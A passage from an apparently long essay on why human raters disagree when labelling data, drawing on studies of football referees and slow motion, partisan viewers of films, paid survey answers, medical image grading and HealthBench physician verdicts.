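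Some of the same researchers have since tried to give referees precedents instead of verdicts. In *SoccerNet-FoulRet*, Jacobus, Sait and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model has to find earlier fouls that would help a referee judge a new one. For each foul they chose up to five candidates, using the existing labels for the type of foul, the offence, the contact and the part of the body. One researcher judged all 3,518 pairs, and a second independently judged 502 of them. They agreed on 67% of those, with a kappa of 0.238. Because the candidates already resembled the original foul on the main recorded facts, the two probably disagreed mostly about which of the remaining differences mattered. They had been instructed to consider where on the pitch the foul happened, for example, since the same tackle is more serious if it stops a likely goal. Precedents may help referees to be consistent,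 but people seem to disagree about which cases are similar about as much as they disagree about the verdict.

### Slow motion, and asking three questions instead of one

Experiments that vary replay speed can help separate what referees see from the standard they apply, because slowing a clip changes how an incident looks without changing what happened.

The concern about slow motion comes partly from experiments that Caruso, Burns and Converse published in 2016, which Spitz, Moors and colleagues describe in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018). People who watched a robber shoot a shop assistant judged the act more intentional in slow motion, and the odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict were four times higher among juries that saw only the slow version. Viewers also judged an illegal hit in American football more intentional in slow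 motion. However, the viewers were lay people, and the sports experiment used a single clip.

Spitz and colleagues tested 88 elite referees from five countries on 60 tackles from real matches. Each referee saw half of the tackles at normal speed and half at a quarter of that speed, watched each clip once, and had ten seconds to decide whether the tackle was a foul and which card to give. Slow motion made the sanctions harsher, multiplying the odds of a more severe one by about 2.5 in the researchers' statistical model. The model's coefficients imply that slow motion raised the chance of a red card from about 6% to 13% for a typical tackle that an expert panel had judged worth a yellow, and from about 41% to 63% for a typical tackle judged worth a red.

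The referees' accuracy, meaning how often they matched the panel, was 61% at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference that was not statistically significant. Harsher verdicts brought referees closer to the panel on some tackles and took them further away on others, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

The researchers suspected that slow motion makes contact look more deliberate because players seem to have more time to choose their actions. They could not check this because they had asked the referees only for verdicts. The contact may instead have looked heavier, or the referees may have become less forgiving after watching a bad tackle for twelve seconds rather than three.

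Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English officials. For each incident, the officials judged whether the contact was light, medium or heavy, whether it was deliberate, and what the sanction should be. Each official saw two clips of an incident in a row, either both at normal speed, both in slow motion, or one of each.

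In slow motion, the officials judged incidents for which the match referee had shown a yellow card as less severe and red-card incidents as more severe, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. They called 54% of incidents deliberate after seeing only slow motion and 56% after only normal speed. That difference could be due to chance, but the test result makes it unlikely that slow motion raised the share by more than about two percentage points.

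The two football studies differed in several ways that might explain the conflict:

| | Spitz and colleagues | Mather and Breivik |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 88 referees from five countries | 80 English referees and assistants |
| Incidents | 60 tackles, nearly all worth a card according to the panel | 60 incidents: 20 fouls without a card, 20 yellow cards, 20 red cards |
| Viewing | One clip, once | Two clips in a row |
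| Action shown in slow motion | The same three seconds or so as at normal speed | 1.5 seconds around the key moment, against 6 seconds at normal speed |
| Questions | Foul and card | Contact, intent and sanction |
| Agreement with an expert panel | 63% in slow motion, 61% at normal speed | 55% at both speeds |
| Sanctions in slow motion | Harsher | Milder for yellow-card incidents, harsher for red |

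The mix of incidents probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the studies' results conflict even for yellow-card incidents. The number of viewings may matter more. A referee who sees a three-second clip once could easily miss how bad a tackle was. Slow motion would help to reveal it, and a second viewing at normal speed might too. Mather and Breivik's slow clips also left out most of the build-up, so their comparison can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of seeing less of the play. Their suggestion that football could relax its restriction on slow motion seems premature while the two studies conflict.

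Whichever study is right about slow motion, Mather and Breivik's three questions, about contact, intent and sanction, are a better model for labelling. Officials who saw the slow clip before the normal one rated the contact as heavier than when they saw the clips in the opposite order, but their judgements of intent and their sanctions did not change significantly. A form that collected only the sanction would have missed this effect. In the main comparison, officials who saw yellow-card incidents in slow motion reported lighter contact and less intent, and gave milder sanctions. The change in all three answers suggests that they were seeing the incidents differently rather than just applying another standard.

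The three answers were not fully independent, because the questions appeared on the same screen. An official who had already decided on a red card could mark the contact as heavy to match. Showing the sanction question only after the official had answered the one about contact would reduce that risk, and giving the two questions to different people would remove it. Each official also has to set a threshold for "heavy", as for "high contact". Asking which part of the boot landed where would be closer to a pure question of fact.

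In the SoccerNet study, one referee answered ten detailed questions about each of 3,901 incidents, and 15 referees gave verdicts on 77 of those incidents without answering the factual questions. If all 15 had also answered those questions, the researchers could have seen how much of the referees' disagreement (a kappa of 0.213) was about the facts.

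## Rival groups watching the same film

The referees in these studies had no obvious reason to favour either team, but Albert Hastorf of Dartmouth College and Hadley Cantril of Princeton University studied viewers who did. In November 1951 their universities played a rough game of American football, which Princeton won. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the game with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. Dartmouth lost 70 yards to penalties and Princeton lost 25. Afterwards the student newspaper at each university blamed the other side.

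### Two counts of the same infractions

Hastorf and Cantril (1954), in *They Saw a Game*, showed one film of the match to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students. While they watched, the students ticked off every infraction of the rules they saw and marked it "mild" or "flagrant". (Later accounts, including the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, describe students judging whether the referee's calls were correct, but that was not the task.) The average counts were:

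| Viewers | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups disagreed about Dartmouth's infractions but counted about the same number for Princeton. If both had simply favoured their own side, the Dartmouth students should have found more Princeton infractions than the Princeton students did. Without neutral viewers, nobody can say whether the Princeton students counted too many Dartmouth infractions or the Dartmouth students too few. The closest thing to an outside judgment is the penalties, which were 70 yards against Dartmouth and 25 against Princeton. That ratio is closer to the Princeton students' count than to the Dartmouth students' even split. This is weak evidence, because penalty yards don't measure the number of infractions and the film followed the ball, leaving out much of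 the field, but it is a reason not to assume that the truth lay halfway between the two counts.

Hastorf and Cantril drew the much bolder conclusion that the game "actually was many different games", each as real to its viewers as the others were to theirs, and that no game existed "out there" for people merely to observe. The published paper thus rules out a single real game, but Cantril may have described one in class. An alumnus recalled in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Unforgettable game and lecture* that Cantril told students two days after the match that there had been three games: the one Princeton fans saw, the one Dartmouth fans saw, and "the real game".

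"They Saw a Game" (1954) cites as evidence a telegram from a Dartmouth graduate who had previewed the film, could not find the infractions he had heard about, and asked the college to send the missing part. *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), from Dartmouth's Rauner Library archive, adds that the college apparently assured him that nothing was missing. He later wrote that "a good many experts" had watched the film and thought it was a good game. He may have failed to see the infractions, or he may have seen every collision but expected something worse after reading the newspapers.

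The students' task has the same weakness. To mark an infraction, a student had to judge both what a player did and whether the rules forbid it. Suppose a Princeton student marked a late tackle on Kazmaier as an infraction and a Dartmouth student did not. They may have disagreed about whether the ball had already left his hand, or about how late a tackle must be to be illegal. The Dartmouth student may also have been watching another player, or may have seen a clear infraction and preferred not to record it.

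The severity marks are inconclusive. Princeton students marked about two flagrant Dartmouth infractions for every mild one, while Dartmouth students marked about equal numbers of each. That works out at roughly 6.5 flagrant and 3.3 mild infractions in the Princeton count, against about 2.2 of each in the Dartmouth count. Most of the gap is in the flagrant infractions, which suggests that the Dartmouth students weren't only letting trivial offences go. However, a stricter reading of the rules could have produced the same pattern by turning mild infractions into flagrant ones and legal contact into mild infractions.

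A less famous part of the study, a survey taken a week after the match, is more informative. Hastorf and Cantril asked 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students whether the game was "clean and fair" or "rough and dirty". At Princeton, 93% chose "rough and dirty", compared with 42% at Dartmouth, but another 39% of the Dartmouth students wrote in "rough and fair". Altogether, 81% of Dartmouth students and 96% of Princeton students called the game rough. The students disagreed mainly about whether that kind of roughness was dirty, which is a disagreement about standards. Many of them had not seen the game, so their answers cannot explain the counts from the film, but they give little reason to think that the two campuses had different games in mind.

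### A car chase and a protest

The US Supreme Court made a similar assumption about video in *Scott v. Harris* (2007). Timothy Scott, a police officer in Georgia, had ended a high-speed chase by deliberately ramming Victor Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. At the hearing, Justice Breyer described Harris driving through a red light and weaving around cars. Harris's lawyer replied, "Well, I didn't see that." Eight of the nine justices thought that, given the police video, no reasonable jury could find for Harris, and they put the video online so that people could see for themselves. The ninth, Justice Stevens, thought the same video supported Harris.

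Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?*, took up the Court's invitation. They gave about 1,350 American adults a list of undisputed facts, showed them the chase and asked how far they agreed with several statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Overall, 74% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified the ramming. The average answers by party were:

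| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.85 | 5.14 | 0.29 |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 4.44 | 4.84 | 0.40 |
| The chase wasn't worth the danger to the public | 3.55 | 2.70 | 0.85 |
| The danger justified ending the chase as Scott did | 4.07 | 4.82 | 0.75 |

The first two statements are about how dangerous the driving was, and the last two are verdicts on the police. The parties were about two to three times as far apart on the verdicts as on the danger. This may be partly because answers about danger were near the top of the scale, which left less room to differ. Participants with egalitarian and hierarchical values, whom Kahan and colleagues identified from earlier questionnaires, were also further apart on the verdicts. Black and white participants differed about as much as the parties did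 on whether the chase was worth the danger. They differed more than the parties did on the other three statements, including by 0.86 on the danger to the police.

Kahan and colleagues attribute such gaps to people's tendency to resolve disputed facts in ways that support their group. The 2009 results also fit a simpler explanation, that people who have had bad experiences with the police draw on them when they judge a chase. Even "great risk of death" is an estimate rather than an observed event. None of the statements concerned the red light, the one thing Breyer and the lawyer had plainly disagreed about seeing, although the participants watched in colour and could have been asked about it.

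Three years later, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues reported an experiment whose results are harder to explain by experience alone. They showed every participant the same film of a demonstration. They told half of them that it was a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that it was a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the policy that excluded openly gay people from the armed forces. To make the film fit both stories, they selected scenes from 90 minutes of footage of a real demonstration against the Westboro Church, which preaches against gay people, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*.

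About 200 people took part, in the role of jurors. The protesters were supposedly suing the police for breaking up the demonstration. The law in question, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, banned intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone who was trying to enter or leave. Participants reported what they had seen and whether it broke that law. Kahan and colleagues divided them by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual or collective responsibility. These are the shares who reported that the protesters had blocked pedestrians:

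| Participants' values | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |

About 200 people were split across eight cells, so each percentage is based on about 25 answers and could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. But all four groups moved in the direction you would expect from their values. Because the researchers assigned the stories and everyone saw the same footage, this is much better evidence of partisan labels than the football film or the car chase.

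Two people can agree that a protester stood on the path and that a pedestrian walked around him, but disagree about whether he "blocked" the way. Whether a protester screamed in somebody's face is less open to interpretation, and the answers to that question followed a similar pattern. So partisanship seems to have affected answers that were close to factual. But the story also gave participants information. Someone who believes that anti-abortion protesters often obstruct clinics might infer obstruction from a shot in which the doorway is hard to see. That inference could be unfair to these protesters even if the person saw the film accurately.

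Professional training may make people less likely to read a rule in a partisan way. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 judges and 800 members of the public. The public divided along cultural lines, but the judges did not, even though they were divided on other political questions. Law students also split, but less than the public. The problems were about what a law meant, so the result does not show that judges would agree about what happened in a film.

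### Whether loyalty changes what people see

All three film studies describe their results in terms of seeing. Firestone and Scholl (2016) argue in *Cognition does not affect perception* that psychologists have used such terms too freely. They use "perception" to mean visual processing and the experience it produces, and they think no study has convincingly shown that beliefs or desires alter perception in this sense. They list six ways an apparent effect on seeing can turn out to be something else.

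In one check, Firestone and Scholl looked for an effect where there should be none. Earlier research had found that people who held a long rod across their body judged a gap to be narrower, supposedly because they could no longer fit through it. Firestone and Scholl had people report the width by adjusting a second gap to match. If the rod really made gaps look narrower, it should have changed how both gaps looked, and the effect should have cancelled out. The effect persisted, so it could not have been the change in vision that the original researchers had claimed.

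A second check is whether people are reporting an experience or a conclusion they drew from it. A third is whether they guessed what the experimenter wanted. People wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but not when the experimenters gave them an innocent explanation for the backpack. The other three are whether the images differed in something simple such as brightness, whether people attended to different things, and whether the effect arose in memory.

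The football and protest studies pass the check on images, because everyone saw the same film. Memory can't explain much of the football result, since the students marked infractions as they watched. The protest participants answered afterwards, so memory could have affected their answers. Both studies are open to the objection about judgement, because deciding whether something was an "infraction" or whether someone was "blocked" is partly a matter of interpretation. Both are also open to the objection that participants guessed what was expected of them. By the time the Princeton students watched the film, people on their campus had agreed for weeks that Dartmouth had played dirty.

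Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017), in *Perception, As You Make It*, reply that Firestone and Scholl rely on intuitions about where perception ends and treat vision as if it worked without context. Much of the disagreement is about attention. Firestone and Scholl accept that people can choose where to look, but they think this changes what reaches the visual system, much as closing one's eyes does. If attention is part of perceiving, then loyalty can affect perception by directing attention.

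Firestone and Scholl's distinction matters less to someone collecting labels than to a psychologist. Hastorf and Cantril quote the sportswriter Red Smith on a boxing fan from Billy Graham's neighbourhood. The fan watches Graham the whole time, so he sees the punches Graham throws and hardly any that Graham takes. His eyesight may be perfect, but his count will be wrong. Asking him to watch the fight again and follow the other boxer should improve his count. Rewatching would help much less with a fan who had counted every punch and scored the round by a different standard.

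### Paying people to be right

Some people may see an item correctly, understand the question and still give the answer that helps their side. Political scientists call this *partisan cheerleading*. In the clearest example, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks surveyed Americans in January 2017, just after Donald Trump's first inauguration. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at that ceremony and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. It's unlikely that so many Trump voters misperceived the photographs, and some had probably recognised them and chose the answer that favoured him.

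Paying people for correct answers is a more general test of whether they are cheering for their side, because a wrong answer then loses them money. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers suited one party, and paid some of them for being right. Payment shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another, according to the working paper quoted by Econlib (2013). When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know" in the second experiment, the gap fell by about 80%. Apparently, many participants hadn't known the answer and had given whichever one suited their party.

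Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found something similar the same year when they asked about the state of the economy. Paying respondents for correct answers cut the partisan gap by roughly half. The researchers suggested that many partisans treat such questions as requests for an opinion unless they have a reason not to. If so, part of what looks like insincerity is a misunderstanding of the question, and clearer instructions might also help.

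The gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers is harder to interpret. Some of it must be sincere, but small payments may not outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party, and people who don't know the answer may honestly guess in its favour. Bullock and Lenz (2019) conclude in their research review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, that partisan gaps often do not reflect considered differences of belief, but that their causes are hard to identify. The reduction in the gap is also ambiguous, because a participant who distrusts official statistics may give the official figure for the money without believing it.

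Later experiments have not settled how much of the partisan divide is cheering. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on work by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, who concluded that most of the divide was genuine, partly because Democrats and Republicans looked for information in different places. In four experiments published in 2023, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked a total of 3,364 Americans to judge whether political headlines were true, a task much closer to data labelling. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because participants more readily accepted true headlines that suited the other party. The size of the effect evidently depends on the question, so a labelling project can't use 30% or 60% to estimate how many of its own partisan labels are insincere.

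A project that copies the "don't know" payment also needs to set the right amount. If a correct yes-or-no label earns $1, a rater with no idea can guess and expect to earn 50 cents, so "don't know" has to pay more than that to make admitting ignorance the better choice. But at 70 cents, a rater who is 65% sure would also earn more on average by saying "don't know", and the project would lose a somewhat informative label.

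### Three explanations of a confident partisan label

Suppose Democratic and Republican raters are checking whether a chatbot's answer misrepresents a senator's voting record, and their labels split by party. Both sides say they are certain. Their confidence doesn't help explain the disagreement, because a person can be as certain of a mistaken observation as of an unusual reading of the rule, and someone who is answering to support their party can claim any level of certainty.

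One explanation is that the raters *perceived different things*, in the broad sense that includes attention. Perhaps the Republicans overlooked a sentence near the end of the answer that mentions a second vote. Researchers can test this by asking, before the verdict, whether and where the answer mentions that vote, then pointing everyone to the passage and asking for the verdict again. If the verdicts converge, the raters had missed something. With a video, researchers can mark the player and the moment instead.

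If everyone finds the sentence and the verdicts still differ, the raters may be *reading the rule differently*. One side may think a brief mention is enough, while the other thinks burying the vote is a misrepresentation. To test whether party loyalty affects how prominent a mention raters require, the project can do as Kahan and colleagues did with the protest and write a second version of the answer, about an equally placed senator from the other party, then assign the versions at random. If raters apply the same threshold to both senators, they have a consistent interpretation that happens to be more common in one party. If their threshold changes with the senator's party, they are applying the rule in a partisan way, whether or not they realise it.

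The swapped version cannot identify the third explanation, *cheering for one's side*, because raters who are cheering will switch as readily as those who are sincerely biased. Paying for correct answers is a better test. The project can mix in factual questions whose answers it has already checked, such as how the senator voted on a certain date, and pay a random half of the raters for getting them right. If payment narrows the gap, some of the unpaid answers were probably cheering or convenient guesses. This test works only for questions that have a correct answer. If raters were paid to match a senior colleague's opinion of what counts as "misrepresents", they would learn to predict the colleague's opinion.

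The causes can also occur together. A loyal rater may skim the answer, miss the sentence, and then stretch the rule when someone points it out. Running the tests on a sample of disputed items should still show which problem is largest, and therefore whether to spend money on better evidence, clearer rules or different incentives. Algorithms that discount one-sided support don't need this diagnosis, but they may discount a side that is right, as the Princeton students may have been about Dartmouth.

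## Doctors reading the same images

Doctors who read the same scan usually have no reason to favor one answer, and when they disagree they can look again. Sometimes an operation or a later scan shows who was right. Medicine is therefore a good field for studying how much disagreement a second look can remove. The second look is usually adjudication, by a senior rater or by the original raters together.

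### Grading photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Doctors screen for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, by photographing the back of the eye and grading the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grade can depend on a single red dot. If the eye has no other signs of the disease, the grade is mild when the dot is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and moderate when it is a small bleed.

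Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. The specialists then met and discussed the photographs they had graded differently until they agreed on each one. Three ophthalmologists without that specialist role graded the same photographs and did not discuss them. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist recorded the likely reason for each:

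| Likely reason | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 36% |
| Image artefact (such as dust on the lens) or a real sign of disease? | 39 | 20% |
| Microaneurysm or bleed? | 30 | 16% |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 13% |
| Bleed or something else? | 19 | 10% |
| Other | 10 | 5% |

Most of these disagreements were factual. A dot is either dust on the lens or part of the eye, even if the photograph is too poor to show which. Only the 26 disputes about extent look like they might concern a threshold. But the specialist who assigned the reasons assumed the consensus was correct, so the table can't show that it was.

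Better evidence comes from the specialists' own changes of mind. Their consensus differed from their earlier majority vote on 113 photographs, and was more severe on 97 of them. On 80 of those 97, the majority had seen no disease. The specialists reopened only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so in each of the 80, one of them had apparently spotted something that the majority vote left out, and then persuaded the other two.

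The specialists also found that they were using different rules. They disagreed about how much bleeding made a case severe rather than moderate, and settled many of these disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. When checking for swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to two optic-disc widths from the centre, although the protocol's limit was one. Examining the photograph more closely could not have shown which distance was right. Krause and colleagues had used two widths for another set of photographs.

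The researchers trained an AI model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary labels and used 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as image resolution. They measured the model's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.986, which put this 2017 model level with individual specialists. Adjudication can't explain the whole gain, because the researchers had also added training photographs and changed the network.

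The benefit of adjudication is clearer in the researchers' tests of image resolution. At the original resolution, a microaneurysm could occupy a pixel or less. Sharper images barely seemed to improve the model's detection of mild or worse disease when the researchers scored it against majority labels, but they raised its AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was scored against adjudicated labels. When labels miss tiny lesions, a model's improved ability to detect them does little to raise its score.

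### Not seen, or seen and misjudged

Radiologists distinguish *perceptual* errors, in which they don't see an abnormality, from *interpretive* or cognitive errors, in which they see it but misjudge what it means. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% are cognitive.

Most of what radiologists call interpretive error is factual error. For example, a radiologist who sees a tumour and reports an old scar has got a fact wrong, and a biopsy could prove it. Two radiologists have an interpretive disagreement, by contrast, when they agree on the size of a small nodule but differ on whether it is large enough to justify another scan.

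The estimate that 60–80% of errors are perceptual comes from reviews of known mistakes. Reviewers call an error perceptual if the radiologist didn't report an abnormality that is visible in hindsight. In 1992, Renfrew and colleagues sorted 182 cases that doctors at an American teaching hospital had presented at problem case conferences. Missed abnormalities and faulty reasoning were the most common types. Cases like these are not a random sample, and a reviewer who already knows where the tumour is will find it easier to see. A report that doesn't mention a shadow also reads the same whether the radiologist missed it or saw it and dismissed it. The true perceptual share could therefore well be lower.

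Error rates depend heavily on which images researchers count. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality, but about 4% for ordinary practice, which includes normal films. It also says that expert opinion determines what counts as an error. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* reserves "error" for cases with no room for dispute and calls a justifiable difference of opinion a "discrepancy". This distinction is useful, but when a reading can only be checked against other radiologists' opinions, it counts as an error once enough of them reject it.

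### Where a second look doesn't help

Breast biopsies range from harmless tissue to invasive cancer. Two diagnoses fall in between. Atypia is abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 biopsies each, from a set of 240. A panel of three experts had already diagnosed all 240 from the same slides, first separately and then together.

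Other research has tested whether pathologists agree with themselves when they see a biopsy again months later. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* gives those figures, which are in the last column:

| Diagnosis | Pathologists' agreement with the panel's consensus | Panel members' agreement with it before discussion | Pathologists' agreement with their own earlier diagnosis |
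|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% | not given |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

Atypia falls between a milder and a more serious category, so pathologists can err in either direction. They gave a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. But DCIS also falls between two categories, and agreement on it was 84%. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary from a US government agency, says that the researchers deliberately chose fairly difficult slides and may have overestimated the error rate. They also gave the participants no standard definitions, which probably matters most for atypia.

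Experts lack an agreed definition of where atypia ends and DCIS begins, according to *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy*. Some pathologists diagnose atypia when cells that look like low-grade DCIS occupy fewer than two ducts or less than 2 mm. Suppose two pathologists agree that a patch measures 1.5 mm and that its cells look like low-grade DCIS. One who applies the size limit will call it atypia, and one who goes by the look of the cells will call it DCIS. A second look at the slide would not settle their disagreement, because neither has overlooked any cells.

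Different personal definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, though. A pathologist with a strict but stable definition would agree with himself nearly every time, but for atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings only 53% of the time. Many of them seem to change their threshold from one day to another.

*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) tested whether discussion would improve agreement. Thirteen expert breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland judged only whether atypia was present in ten biopsies on which a local group had already failed to agree. After two meetings, their agreement rose from 64% to 77%, and the number of unanimous cases rose from two to four.

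The majority reversed in two cases when the experts voted again, though four of them didn't take part the second time. One case went from 10–3 in favour of atypia to 6–3 against, so at least three experts must have changed their minds. The other went from 7–6 in favour to 6–3 against, which could have happened without anyone changing their mind if the four absentees had all voted for atypia. Some experts treated disorderly alignment of the cells as a sign of atypia, while others treated it as a sign of its absence, so they could agree about how the cells were arranged and still reach opposite diagnoses.

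Outcomes don't settle these disputes either. All ten women had benign tissue at a follow-up procedure and a normal mammogram a year later. But atypia only raises the risk of cancer, so one good outcome doesn't show that a diagnosis of atypia was wrong. Following thousands of women could show which definition best predicts cancer, but doctors would still have to decide how much extra risk justifies another procedure and five years of annual mammograms, the UK's follow-up for this kind of atypia.

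### Which disputes discussion settles

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied technologists who divide overnight sleep recordings into 30-second windows and assign each window a stage of sleep. Twelve panels of three disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). The panellists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online, and had to cite a rule from the scoring guidelines and say how far the evidence met it. After everyone had taken a turn, 1,667 of the disputes (37%) remained.

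Some of the disagreement came from how the signals were displayed. Panellists who had scaled the signals differently disagreed more at first, but those disputes were no harder to settle than the rest. In an earlier trial, adjusting the display sometimes produced agreement without any argument. Disputes were more likely to persist when the signal kept changing within the window, which made the window's stage less clear.

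The best predictor of a lasting dispute was panellists citing different features of the recording, especially slow brain waves. This is partly circular, because slow waves are the mark of deep sleep, so a panellist who argues for deep sleep will cite them and an opponent will not. Disagreement about whether the sleeper had made a large movement was associated with disputes that the panel settled.

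The same researchers had already run a similar study outside medicine. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), small groups of online workers discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a particular place. Groups were less likely to agree when their members attributed the dispute to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. However, they gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree. Disputes about sarcasm were not significantly harder to settle than disputes about places, even though workers disagreed about sarcasm more often at first.

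### Evidence or seniority

People can also agree because one of them has more authority. Before the sleep study, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three technologists settle disputes in person and found that the most dominant member, or the one who seemed most expert, sometimes swayed the discussion. A video call had similar problems. In the main study they therefore replaced names with pseudonyms and hid everyone's background. Panels with mixed professional credentials still settled more of their disputes than other panels, a difference that deference to visible titles can't explain.

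The retina specialists met face to face, so they had no such protection. Pressure from the majority can't explain the 80 photographs on which one specialist persuaded the other two, but pressure from a respected colleague could. The consensus was also closest to the original grades of one specialist, who had found 82% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 75% and 74% for the others. That specialist may have been the best at spotting disease or the most persuasive. Most of the changes added disease, which favours the first explanation, since anyone who sees a microaneurysm can point to it and let the others look. But dust can resemble a microaneurysm, so this evidence is not conclusive.

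The experiment with online workers provides more direct evidence that reasons matter. Workers gave more accurate answers after discussing a disputed sentence, but not after only learning that others disagreed or reconsidering their answers. These two comparison groups were small, with 26 and 24 people. Surprisingly, groups in which one person did most of the writing were more likely to settle a dispute, and to settle it correctly, so one talkative member is not enough to show that the others gave in.

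A labelling project could check its own adjudication in a similar way, by showing the decisive piece of evidence to new raters without saying who found it or what the panel decided. If these raters reach the panel's verdict and raters who haven't seen the evidence don't, the evidence probably persuaded the panel. This check works for a missed lesion, but for a boundary like atypia there may be no decisive evidence to show. In that case, the panel's agreement is better understood as a new rule that someone should write down.

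### Doctors grading AI answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. To check the grading, OpenAI had doctors judge whether a given answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, nearly all with exactly two graders, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

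Doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases. They said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two doctors answering at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, which makes kappa only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's own range of 55% to 75% for agreement between doctors. The lower figures probably come from a score that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

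Differences between individual doctors, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 82% to noise in how doctors judge particular cases. But their model does not separate out the quality of each answer, so the 82% also includes the difference between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, and therefore doesn't measure how much disagreement is unavoidable.

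The most useful result is that graders disagreed more often when the user's question left out something important or was ambiguously worded. Other doctors had agreed on whether a question had such gaps for 8,526 of the cases. Among these, graders split on 28% of the cases with gaps and 13% of those without any uncertainty. The figure was also 13% when the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that more detail from the user would not have removed it. This makes sense, because two doctors who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt. But when a user mentions chest pain and not their age, each doctor may imagine a different patient.

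These gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. The comparison is between different questions, which may also have differed in other ways. A better test would add the missing detail to a question for half of the doctors and check whether they agree with each other more than the other half do. OpenAI's data also can't show how often the doctors would contradict themselves, because none of them graded the same case twice. If they are as inconsistent as pathologists are about atypia, some of their disagreements don't reflect a lasting difference of opinion. Having the doctors regrade a sample of cases would show how many, and should be done before anyone tries to adjudicate the rest.

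## Asking about features or asking about violations

Several of the earlier cases suggest asking raters what they observed as well as what they concluded. A developer might go further and ask only about features, then have software apply the rule to them, to keep each rater's interpretation out of the label. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether verdicts computed this way match the ones people give when asked directly whether the rule was violated. They don't, and this is the main objection to splitting verdicts into parts to clean up labels.

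### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a set of guidelines for an online forum. Each listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For each code, they chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present.

Online workers in the United States and Canada labelled the items. One group never saw the rule and only reported whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked at least one. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

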